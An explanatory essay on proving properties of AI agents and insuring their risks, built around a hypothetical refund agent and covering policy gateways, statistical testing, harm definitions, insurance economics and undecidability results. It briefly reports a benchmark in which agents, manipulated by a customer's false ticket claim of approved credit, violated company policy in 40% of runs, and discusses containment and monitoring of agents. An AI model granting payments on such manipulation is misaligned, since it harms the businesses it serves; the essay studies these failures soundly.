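# Guarantees and insurance for AI safety: which properties can be verified, and which risks can be priced

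## What a guarantee and an insurance policy each promise

A company that uses an AI system can seek two kinds of promise about it. A guarantee is a claim about how the system will behave, based on a mathematical proof or on statistics from testing. An insurance policy is a contract in which an insurer agrees, in return for a payment called a premium, to pay if the system causes a kind of loss described in the contract. Engineers have proved things about ordinary software for decades, and insurers have covered new machinery for much longer. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and agents, are difficult for both professions because their behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written line by line, and because the same request can get a different answer on a different day.

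Work on both promises is under way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several research programmes that aim at AI systems guaranteed to meet a written requirement, or at least to meet it with a probability that someone can guarantee. On the insurance side, as Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports, some large insurers have started to exclude AI risks from their policies while start-ups compete to cover them. (Trout works for one of the start-ups, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.)

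As a running example, suppose an online retailer deploys an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent is a language model that reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and can call a payment tool that moves money. The retailer wants assurance that the agent will not make wrong payments, such as refunding too much, paying the wrong person, or refunding goods that were never returned.

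The retailer cannot assign the loss to the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's web page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages. The sum is small, but such losses can add up when an agent repeats the same mistake across many transactions.

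### Four kinds of assurance for one agent

The retailer can make some payments impossible, whatever the model outputs. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, published by Amazon's cloud company, AWS, describes a product AWS sells that treats the model as untrusted and puts the control outside it. The agent's calls to its tools pass through a gateway, which blocks any call that no written rule permits. One rule permits refunds below $500, so a request for $600 fails, however persuasive the customer was. The argument amounts to a small proof: the payment tool acts only on calls that pass the gateway, and the gateway passes no refund call of $500 or more, so no such refund takes place.

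Each step depends on an assumption. The gateway's code must work as its designers intended, which *Containment Verification* (2026) shows how to prove for one small agent framework. The agent must also have no other route to the payment tool, since AWS's product controls only the traffic that the retailer sends through the gateway. Even then, the proof doesn't rule out wrong refunds under $500. If the agent sends $40 to someone who never returned the jacket, the gateway lets the payment through.

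For those smaller errors, the retailer can use testing. Suppose its staff draw 1,000 requests at random, run the agent on them, check every decision by hand and find no mistakes. If the agent's true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 clean results would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. The retailer can then state with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 0.3%. At 100,000 refunds a year, that bound still allows for about 300 wrong ones. A statistical guarantee is a bound like this on a failure rate, with a stated confidence and stated assumptions about how the cases were drawn.

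The guarantee depends heavily on the assumption about how requests are drawn. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 current models as agents inside a simulated company, on 41 tasks that each contained a temptation. In one task, a customer claims in a support ticket comment that the company has already approved a 20% credit, but the staff's record shows that the customer is not eligible. Of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 918 (40%) contained a violation, and the four best models failed in 22 to 24% of theirs. A retailer with mostly honest customers should expect a far lower rate. That might change if its weak spot became known on a fraud forum, and its random sample from last spring would then no longer represent the requests that come in.

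A record of past use is easier to get than a designed test, but it is weaker evidence. Suppose the agent has processed 200,000 refunds and the retailer knows of a dozen bad ones. That count includes only the errors the retailer found, and customers who receive too much money seldom report it. The record also describes the agent as it was, and the supplier may replace the underlying model next month. Insurers' usual methods assume that past losses predict future ones, and Trout similarly warns that this assumption may not hold for AI because it changes so quickly.

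Finally, the retailer can buy an insurer's promise to pay. The agent still issues the wrong refund, but the retailer recovers money afterwards, provided that the insurer is solvent and the contract's wording covers the loss. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), cover that the Lloyd's of London market launched in 2025 through the start-up Armilla pays for court claims by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. That would fit a case like Moffatt's. It would not obviously help a retailer whose agent has refunded too much, because customers don't sue over being overpaid.

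### Properties, specifications and verifiers

The vocabulary of proof needs some care, since everyday words such as "safe" and "correct" hide several distinctions.

A **property** is a statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false. "The agent never refunds more than the customer paid" is a property. "The agent treats customers decently" is not one until someone defines what would count as a breach. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which examines automated ways of grading agents, gives a refund agent eight rules that differ in how clearly they define a breach. One requires the agent to refund exactly the amount that the eligibility check authorised, which a program can test by comparing two numbers. Another requires the agent's closing reply to assert only what its observations support, so a person or another model has to interpret the reply to check it.

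A **specification** is a property written in a language precise enough for a machine to work with. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already holds. In code, this policy becomes a membership test, which checks whether the proposed destination is on the list of permitted ones for that order. In the worked example, a customer who paid by gift card asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The test stops that payment, and $989.70 goes to the gift card.

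A specification can misstate what people want, and proving that a system meets it won't correct the mistake. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a page of product documentation, starts from the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less" but gives a rule that permits only amounts *less than* 500, so a refund of exactly $500 is wrongly refused. AWS also supplies an analysis tool that finds some faulty rules, such as one that permits a refund only if the customer is both a gold and a platinum member, which no customer can be. But "less than 500" is a consistent rule, so only someone who remembers what the retailer wanted could object to it.

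A **verifier** is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and tries to establish that the system meets the specification. It is **sound** if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and **complete** if it approves every system that meets it. If the specification is "no refund of $500 or more", an unsound verifier might approve a gateway that lets a $700 refund through when the amount arrives in another currency, and the retailer would find out only after paying it. An incomplete verifier might reject a gateway that meets the specification, which would lose the retailer time or a product, but no money in refunds. Neither property is enough on its own, because a verifier that approves nothing is sound and one that approves everything is complete.

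Real verifiers can therefore return "don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". *Tether* (2026), a system that monitors agents against a written policy, states the desired safety condition as a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and has a language model try to write the proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the condition holds, even though an unreliable model wrote the proof. If the attempt fails, the result is inconclusive, because the policy may be faulty or the model may have missed a proof that exists.

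The option of answering "don't know" also matters in theory, because undecidability results show that for programs in general no verifier can be sound, complete and certain to finish. A verifier that may abstain can stay sound and still finish every time. An abstention is not evidence that the agent misbehaves, but it gives the retailer no reason to trust the agent either. Often the sensible response is to simplify the system until the verifier can answer. AWS did this with Cedar, its rule language, which excludes loops and stored state so that analysis stays tractable. Without stored state, however, a rule cannot keep count of the day's refunds on its own. *Tether* takes on the harder task of proving a theorem that covers sequences of permitted actions of any finite length.

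Some properties also depend on facts outside the software. For example, "The agent never pays for goods that did not come back" depends partly on what is in the returned parcels. Proving it requires what *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) calls a **world model**, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the proof holds relative to that description. If a warehouse worker scans an empty box as a return, the agent pays for missing goods even though the proof is still valid.

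### How insurance works

Suppose 10,000 retailers run refund agents, and each has a 1% chance in any year of a fault that costs it $100,000. A single retailer will lose either nothing or $100,000 that year, and it cannot plan for either. Across all the retailers, the expected number of losses is 100 and the expected total is $10 million. If the faults are independent, the number of losses has a standard deviation of about 10, so the total will fall between roughly $8 million and $12 million in 19 years out of 20. Each retailer can then exchange a small chance of a large loss for a steady payment of about $1,000 a year. This is called pooling. *Insuring AI* (Lior, 2022) lists it as the first function of insurance, followed by loss spreading and the reduction and shifting of risk.

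That $1,000 is the **fair premium**, the expected payout on a policy before the insurer adds anything for costs, profit and uncertainty. The margin for uncertainty builds a reserve for bad years and protects the insurer if it has the odds wrong. If the chance of a fault is really 3%, the fair premium is $3,000, and pooling more policies won't make up the difference. Actuaries have several formulas for the margin, but all of them require an estimate of how far off the odds could be.

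This arithmetic depends heavily on the retailers' losses being independent. If all 10,000 retailers use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update hits them all at once, the fair premium is still $1,000. But the insurer then pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

How much the insurer owes depends on the contract's deductible and limit. The deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder bears. If the deductible is $10,000, the insurer pays the retailer $90,000 for a $100,000 loss, and the fair premium drops to $900. The limit is the most that the insurer will pay. If the limit is $250,000, a retailer that loses $400,000 bears $150,000 of the loss.

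The insurer also faces **adverse selection**, the tendency of riskier customers to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose half the retailers are careful, with an expected loss of $500 a year, and half are careless, with an expected loss of $1,500. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone $1,000. The careful retailers find this a bad bargain and leave, so the average loss among those who stay climbs towards $1,500, and the insurer has to raise the premium to match. This explains why underwriters of cyber insurance, according to Trout, assess an applicant's security at length before they accept it. A proof about the refund agent's gateway would help the insurer even if it covered only part of the agent's behaviour, because a careless retailer would have trouble producing one.

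**Moral hazard** arises after a policy is sold, when the policyholder takes less care because someone else will bear the loss. An insured retailer may raise the refund cap from $500 to $5,000, or stop paying the employee who used to review odd cases. Deductibles are one remedy, because they leave the policyholder with something to lose. Insurers can also make a safety standard a condition of cover, monitor the policyholder, charge less for safer practice, or refuse a claim after gross negligence. Whether these measures do more than undo the harm caused by the insurance itself is disputed. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in a way that encourages firms to reduce them. Trout replies that insurance can lower total harm where firms had too little reason to take care to begin with. He gives the example of a fireproof house, which also protects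 the neighbours. Its owner ignores that benefit, but an insurer of the whole street takes it into account. The argument is sound, but it depends on one insurer covering most of the street.

An insurer can promise only as much as its capital supports, and volatile losses tie up more capital. **Reinsurance** is insurance for insurers. The retailers' insurer pays a second company to take over part of its losses, often the part above some large sum. The reinsurer can pool losses from refund agents with losses from earthquakes and shipwrecks, which have unrelated causes. This spreads the loss more widely than one insurer could, but somebody must still hold enough capital to cover the year with $1 billion in losses.

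### Why an insurer can do without a proof

A proof establishes a property of one system. If the retailer's gateway cannot pass a $500 refund, that remains true however many other companies use refund agents. To set a premium, an insurer needs to know much less about any single agent. A motor insurer doesn't know which of its drivers will crash in March, but it makes money as long as the average loss per driver is close to what it predicted.

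Trout offers two pieces of evidence that insurers can price risk well enough on average even with poor information. Cyber insurers have struggled to price individual clients, but in aggregate they have kept payouts well under control as a share of premiums. In the 1970s, insurers of American nuclear plants had very little data but estimated that serious incidents would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report had estimated once in 20,000. The nuclear case is a single success, picked by an advocate of insurance, and a premium that is right to within an order of magnitude can still be several times too low. But it shows that insurers can set a usable price without a long record of losses or a proof of safety.

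So an insurer may well cover the retailer's refunds under $500, for which no proof is available, if it can sell the same policy to enough companies whose agents fail for unrelated reasons. It may also turn away a retailer that can prove no refund will exceed $500. That cap applies to each refund separately, so an agent that wrongly paid $499 on each of 100,000 requests would stay within it and cost $49.9 million. If the fault lay in a model that the insurer's other clients also use, their claims would come in the same week.

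## Writing alignment down as a checkable property

So far, the retailer's rules have compared an amount or an account with a written limit. People usually expect more than that from an AI system. They want it to be "harmless", or "aligned", which roughly means that it does what the people it serves intend. How much of this a specification can hold becomes clearer with four statements about the refund agent, in rising order of ambition:

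- It makes no refund above $100 without approval.
- Its replies do not depend on a secret.
- It causes no harm.
- It does what its users would endorse on reflection.

### Refunds above $100

The refund rule depends on refund calls and approvals, and software can log both. A violation is a refund call above $100 with no earlier approval for the same order. The retailer has to decide who may approve refunds and settle details that the English sentence doesn't specify, such as whether two refunds of $70 on one order count as $140. A program can then find violations in the log without human help.

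Computer scientists call this a **safety property**, meaning that every violation shows up in a finite record and nothing that happens later can undo it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the general form. Let B(p, t) mean that program p performs a forbidden action within its first t steps. Then p is safe if and only if B(p, t) is false for every t. One unapproved $140 refund in a log proves the agent unsafe, but a clean log doesn't prove it safe, because the next step could be forbidden.

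A **liveness property** requires that something eventually happens, for example that every customer eventually gets an answer. In Pérez-Acle's version, for every input n there must be some time t by which the program has returned a valid answer. No finite record can disprove this property, because a customer who has waited three weeks may still get a reply tomorrow. Answers to the first 10,000 customers don't prove it either. The retailer would therefore set a deadline. "Every customer gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property, because a log can show that 24 hours passed without a reply.

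### Secrets and pairs of runs

Suppose the agent can see the maximum that staff would accept to settle a complaint, and the retailer doesn't want the agent's replies to depend on it. If the agent offers a customer $40, the transcript doesn't show whether the secret maximum influenced the offer. To find out, the retailer has to run the agent twice on the same complaint, once with a maximum of $60 and once with $90, and compare the replies. A violation is a pair of runs whose replies differ, even if each run looks acceptable by itself. Properties that compare several runs are called hyperproperties.

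In the simplest case, where the secret is a single bit, Pérez-Acle's confidentiality rule requires Out(p, 0) = Out(p, 1), where Out is the complete sequence of values the program publishes for each value of the secret. Somebody must decide what counts as published. The rule ignores timing, so an agent that replies at once when the ceiling is low but pauses first when it is high would pass, although a customer could learn something from the pause.

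Two runs that publish different values at the same position prove a leak. But if one run has published three messages and the other two, an observer cannot tell whether the shorter run has finished or is just slow. Some leaks therefore never show up in a finite pair of records. The rule also assumes a deterministic program. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two replies can differ even if the secret had no influence. For such a system, the property has to compare the probabilities of the possible replies, which tests can only estimate.

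All these rules have short, exact formal statements, even though, as a later section explains, no algorithm can confirm compliance for every program.

### Harm as a comparison with what did not happen

"The agent causes no harm" covers events that the retailer's logs don't record, such as a missed rent payment or a ruined week. Whether it holds also depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died anyway, whereas treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own.

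Their definition compares the actual outcome with the outcome of a chosen default action:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome, and ā the default action. Y(ā) is the outcome the default would have produced, and U measures how well off the affected person is. The harm h is a sum over every outcome y′ that the default might have produced. Each term is how much better off the person would have been under y′ (zero if she would not have been), multiplied by the probability of y′ given what actually happened. Averaging h over the possible outcomes y gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

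For the two treatments, let U be 1 if the patient survives and 0 if the patient dies, and let the default be no treatment. Expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies after treatment and would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues assume three independent traits: 50% of patients can survive the disease untreated, 40% don't respond to treatment 1, and 20% are fatally allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 never kills a patient who would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills the allergic patients, half of whom would have survived untreated, so its harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

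These figures depend heavily on the assumed traits. A clinical trial of either treatment would show the same survival rates, 50% without treatment and 80% with it. Based on those rates alone, the harm could be anything from 0 to 0.2, because the 20% who die after treatment might all have died without it or might all have lived. Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. So, unlike an unapproved refund, a violation of "causes no harm" can't be identified from a record alone. Identifying one also requires a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what causes what.

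The definition also depends on two judgements, the utility function and the default action. If a doctor withholds treatment 1 when clinical guidelines require it, the natural default is treatment 1, so the doctor has done harm. If a passing stranger does the same, the natural default is no treatment, so the harm is zero.

Even with sensible inputs, the formula gives a poor answer when a second cause would have produced the same loss. Suppose the retailer's agent wrongly cancels a customer's $50 store credit at noon, and a faulty clean-up script would have deleted it at midnight. The credit would be gone by morning either way, so h = 0, though most people would say that the agent harmed the customer. Richens and colleagues discuss a case of the same form, with two thieves, and propose counting only some causal paths. In the store credit example, the analyst assumes that the script still deletes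 nothing, as actually happened, and works out that the customer would have kept the credit if the agent had left it alone, so the harm is $50.

But the analyst has to choose which paths to count, and Richens and colleagues show that no single choice suits every case. A thief who takes $1 from Bob, and so prevents a second thief from taking $2, seems to harm him, while someone who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture arguably does not. The two stories have the same causal model, and the formula gives the intuitive answers only if the analyst counts some of the paths for the theft and all of them for the shooting.

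The measure can still be useful for decisions. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where a larger λ makes the decision-maker more averse to causing harm. In their model of doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a further problem when there are more than two options. They rank six outcomes for a tuberculosis patient from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects) and imagine three options:

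| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five-sixths, 6 for the rest |

At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A hospital that switched whenever the new treatment helped at least as many patients as it harmed would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than at the start.

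This objection is weaker than it looks, because it counts the patients who lose but ignores how much they lose. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on AI systems that learn by trial and error, defines both a harm rate (the share of people made worse off) and a harm value (the expected loss). The formula above weighs losses by size. If we use the ranks as utilities, all three options average 3.5, so gains and losses cancel in every pair and the circle disappears. When λ is above zero, however, whichever option is the default comes out best, because switching to either of the others harms somebody and brings no average gain.

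### A default level of welfare

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of welfare that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome leaves her below that default and choosing the action over some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. The test for causation lets the analyst hold other facts at their actual values. The cancelled store credit therefore counts as harm if the customer could expect to keep it, even though the script would have deleted it later.

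The default utility also separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who could expect one, but not a waiter in a country where tips are unusual. Beckers and colleagues accept that people will disagree about the default, and see it as a merit that their definition shows where the disagreement lies.

The list of alternatives can matter just as much. In one of their cases, a self-driving car cannot stop in time and steers into a fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. If its only other option was to hit the stationary car ahead, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because that crash would have injured him more. Bob insists that he could have swerved clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, the car strictly harmed him.

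The two groups have criticised each other's definitions. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is zero because the doctor took the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that the right baseline here is "no treatment". This answers the objection, but the analyst has to know which baseline makes sense before using the formula.

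Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to their own definition of harm. Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from him, and Eve gives him the same amount, so he has $1 again. If his default is $1, the theft did not harm him under their definition. The analyst could raise the default, but it would then depend on how much Alice stole. A retailer could easily face this case, for instance if its agent charges a customer twice and staff repay her the same evening.

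Both definitions are precise enough for a machine to apply once someone supplies the utilities, defaults, options and causal model. Most of the moral judgement goes into choosing those inputs.

### What users would endorse on reflection

A refund decision violates the last statement on the list if users would reject it given all the facts and time to think. Nobody has made that judgement, and it isn't obvious which users count. A customer whose claim the agent refused may object, while other shoppers may approve because fraud raises the prices they pay. The same person might support a strict policy in general but resent it when it applies to her. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) adds that people may not know which specification they prefer.

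The retailer could instead have fifty customers read the file, hear both sides for an hour, and vote, with a majority against the agent's decision counting as a violation. This makes violations observable, but a longer hearing or a different panel might reverse the vote, and the procedure cannot show which result reflects what users would really endorse. Insurance has an advantage over proof here because it can rely on a court's judgement after the event. A liability policy can pay when the court awards damages, whereas a proof needs a violation to be defined in advance.

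### Whether harm can be specified at all

In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) claims to prove that no specification can capture harm completely. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about the true verdict O (harmful or not), and the mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification I removes. Young's theorem states that I(O; I) < H(O) whenever O is "external" to the specification. In the proof sketch, Young reasons that an external O contains information the specification lacks, so the specification cannot remove all the uncertainty about O.

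The argument depends on what "external" means. By definition, I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I), where H(O | I) is the uncertainty about O that remains for someone who has the specification. If "external" means that O contains information missing from I, then H(O | I) is above zero by assumption, and the theorem only restates its premise. If it means that people settle the truth outside the software, the premise can be false, because H(O | I) can still be zero. For example, the retailer's managers decide outside the software which refunds need approval, but a program can copy their $100 rule exactly.

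Young also offers a conjecture based on ambiguity. People attach several meanings to "harm", so the distribution over meanings has positive entropy, and Young infers that a gap must remain. This doesn't follow, because a fair coin toss also has positive entropy, one bit, and a photograph of the coin supplies the whole bit. Young is still right that the meaning of harm varies with people and circumstances, as it does for the waiters.

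In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more careful argument from information theory. In their model, a designer sends an agent a message about which outcomes are desirable, and the agent builds a scoring rule from the message and maximises it. They prove that, under stated conditions, a safe scoring rule would need an impractically long message, whether the designer writes the rule by hand or trains it from data. These conditions are demanding, since the agent must be extremely capable, the rule must be fixed and score only outcomes, and maximising an arbitrary rule must have far worse results than acting at random. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives useful results. Their theorem is a serious warning about giving a very powerful system a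 goal, but it does not rule out a limit on individual actions, such as the refund cap.

### Three failures and their remedies

Arguments about specification often mix up three failures. One is the lack of an agreed target, as when Bob and the car's manufacturer disagree about which options to consider. Somebody with authority has to decide, because better mathematics won't settle the disagreement.

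In other cases people largely agree on the target but nobody can state it formally. Most people recognise a callous reply to a grieving customer, for example. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* lists email drafting and translation among tasks that are extremely hard to specify, and reports a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code.

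A formal statement can also fail to match what people intended, like the gateway rule that wrongly refused a refund of exactly $500. Staff can find such gaps by testing the rule on awkward cases before anyone tries to prove that the agent obeys it. Training the agent on human feedback doesn't avoid the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that the feedback then serves as the specification and can be wrong in the same ways.

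People who think broad targets are workable usually propose a substitute for the full definition, and proposals for guaranteed safe AI need one too. The most cautious substitute is a narrow rule that forbids more than necessary, such as sending every refund above $100 to a person. This rule will delay many harmless refunds, and it doesn't prevent the harm of wrongly refusing one. Sawant and Stensrud prefer a simpler definition of harm, on which a treatment is harmful if its average utility is below that of standard care. Trial data can show whether a treatment is harmful in this sense, and the resulting rankings are never circular. But the definition again makes treatments 1 and 2 equally good, the result that Richens and colleagues set out to avoid.

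A learned specification is a model trained on people's judgements, and it can represent a target that nobody knows how to write down. But a proof would show only that the agent satisfies the learned model, including its mistakes. Richens and colleagues also prove a limit on any objective that scores only circumstances, actions and outcomes, including one learned from feedback. Under mild assumptions, there is always some change in the environment after which an agent that maximises the objective may cause needless harm, even if it retrains after the change. The theorem does not show how likely such a change is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) attributes the problem to fixing a specification once and for all, which suggests revising it as conditions change, but each revision would need a new proof.

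The retailer could also keep several definitions of harm and give each a weight, such as 60% for financial loss, 30% for distress and 10% for loss of privacy. The agent may act only if definitions with at least 95% of the weight permit the action. Otherwise, it asks a person. This fits Young's practical advice to build systems that recognise uncertainty about harm and act cautiously. But the weights and the threshold are now part of the specification. At 95%, any one of the three definitions can block an action, so the agent may have to ask about nearly everything, while at 85% it could ignore privacy altogether.

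## What undecidability rules out

Suppose everyone agrees that the retailer's refund software must never issue a refund of $500 or more. Even then, no verifier can read the code of any refund program it is given and always report correctly whether the program complies.

### The halting problem

The **halting problem** is to determine, from a program's code and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. A question like this is **decidable** if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every case. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable.

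Suppose a program D could decide whether any program halts on any given input. We could then write a program G that takes a program's code as input and uses D to find out whether that program halts when given its own code. If D outputs "halts", G loops forever, and if D outputs "runs forever", G stops. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G.

It is still possible to confirm that a program halts, because anyone can run it and wait for it to stop. A class of programs is **confirmable** if an algorithm eventually recognises every member, though it may run forever on non-members. Programs that halt are therefore confirmable, but programs that run forever are not, because if both were, running the two recognising algorithms side by side would always give an answer eventually, which would solve the halting problem.

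### From halting to refunds

Now take any program M and any input w, and build a refund program with two steps:

1. Run M on w, with no connection to the payment tool.
2. If M finishes, refund $600.

This program breaks the $500 limit if M halts on w, and otherwise refunds nothing. A verifier that classified every refund program correctly would have to classify this one correctly, and its output would show whether M halts on w. Since M can be any program and w any input, the verifier would solve the halting problem.

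*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction with a routine that harms humans in place of the refund. No program can therefore decide, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm humans.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for alignment. The paper assumes there is already a "judge", a function that takes a model's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. Even with a perfect judge, no verifier can decide for every model whether all its outputs would pass. The informal proof resembles Turing's. For any candidate verifier, it describes a model that runs the verifier on the model's own code, then produces a bad output if the verdict is "aligned" and a good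 one if it is "misaligned".

Both results are cases of **Rice's theorem** (1953). A **semantic property** is a property of what a program does, regardless of how its code is written. Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property, meaning one that some programs have and others don't, is undecidable. The proof assumes that a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, and starts with a program q that has it. (If the silent program has the property, q is one that lacks it.) A new program then silently runs M on w and, if M finishes, behaves exactly like q. Whether this new program has the property depends on whether M halts.

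Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about the code itself. For example, a verifier can read the code to check whether it contains a call to the payment tool. Alfonseca and colleagues omit the word "semantic" when they state the theorem, which makes it sound broader than it is.

### Which verdicts can have evidence

Pérez-Acle, in the preprint that supplied the formal rules for safety, secrecy and response, considers a verifier held to a less demanding standard. It may search forever, but it must back each verdict with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For the refund limit, the certificate of a violation is the number of steps after which the program issues the forbidden refund. Anyone can check it by running the program for that many steps. Compliance has no such certificate in general, because the two-step program complies exactly when M never halts, and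 no general method can confirm that a program never halts.

For the other two rules, that replies must not depend on a secret and that every customer must eventually get an answer, neither compliance nor violation is confirmable. Pérez-Acle proves this with four more programs, each built around an arbitrary M:

| What the program does | What is true exactly when M never halts |
|---|---|
| Runs M, then publishes the secret | It keeps the secret |
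| Publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0; if the secret is 1, runs M first and then publishes 0 | It leaks the secret |
| For customer number n, runs M for n steps; loops forever if M has halted by then, and otherwise answers | It answers every customer |
| Runs M, and answers only if M finishes | It leaves customers without an answer |

An algorithm that confirmed every program of any one of these kinds would also confirm non-halting. The second program is perhaps the least obvious case. If M never halts, the program publishes a 0 when the secret is 0 and nothing when the secret is 1. No finite pair of records can prove this leak.

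A more general theorem gives the exact condition for a rule about visible behaviour to have certificates. Every program that satisfies the rule must produce a finite record proving that it does, whatever it does later, and an algorithm must be able to list those records. The condition holds for "has issued a $600 refund" but not for "will never issue one". Pérez-Acle therefore advises rule writers to require something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. This helps, but a finite record covers only finitely many inputs. A certificate could show that the agent logs an approval before refunding each of 1,000 named test orders, but not that it does so for every possible order.

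Some programs are short and readable, yet nobody can currently certify them. Goldbach's conjecture, which is neither proved nor refuted, holds that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. A program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and refunds $600 when it finds an exception, complies with the refund limit if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran a program of this form up to 2,000,004 without a violation, as expected, since there is no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸. A similar program, built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, violated the limit at step 1,001.

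The Goldbach program can't yet be certified because the conjecture is unproved, not because of undecidability. If someone proves the conjecture, the proof will certify the program. Undecidability applies to an infinite collection of programs, not to any single program in it.

### A program that runs its own verifier

The retailer might accept all this and ask only for a sound verifier that certifies nearly every compliant program. From the code of any such verifier, Pérez-Acle constructs a compliant program that it misses. The program searches for a certificate that would make the verifier approve this very program. If it finds one, it refunds $600. (A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.)

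If the verifier accepted a certificate for the program, the program would eventually find that certificate and break the limit, so the verifier would be unsound. With a sound verifier, the program therefore searches forever and never refunds anything. It complies with the limit, but the verifier cannot certify it. The construction adds little code to the verifier's own. For four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, it added fewer than 950 characters each time, and none of the resulting programs performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps.

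The retailer could add the missed program to its approved list by hand, since the argument above proves the program safe if the verifier is sound. But the enlarged verifier would miss another program, constructed in the same way. Every sound verifier for this rule misses infinitely many compliant programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding them to the list would produce a sound verifier that confirms every compliant program, which is impossible.

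### What a time limit buys

Most deployed programs have a time limit. It is decidable whether a program issues a forbidden refund within its first T steps, because a verifier can run the program for T steps and check. The retailer might hope for a verifier that answers sooner by reading the code.

Pérez-Acle proves that a verifier which is always right must use about the whole step limit on some program. The proof uses a program that runs the verifier on the program's own code. If the verdict is "safe", the program issues the forbidden refund, and if the verdict is "unsafe", it stops without issuing one. Any verdict that leaves the program enough time to act before the limit is therefore wrong. A simulation tested eight verifiers, each on a program built to contradict it, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The verifier that ran programs for the full limit was right every time, and the other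 seven, including one that ran them for half the limit, were wrong every time.

Finite memory also makes verification possible in principle, but it can still be impractical. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so a verifier can run it until a state repeats, after which the program only cycles through states it has already visited. With 300 bits, that could take about 10⁹⁰ steps. A verifier that is always correct also needs roughly as much memory as the largest program it checks.

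In the worst case, checking a program in advance takes at least as much computation as running it in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden call if the program attempts it. The retailer's gateway already works this way.

### One verifier for every program

These theorems all concern a single verifier that must handle every program. They don't prevent anyone from proving a particular program safe, and the retailer needs a verdict only on the one it plans to run. If that program reads an amount, compares it with 500 and passes on only smaller amounts, the proof takes a few lines. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), replies that the theorem does not preclude practical work on the safety of future AI systems.

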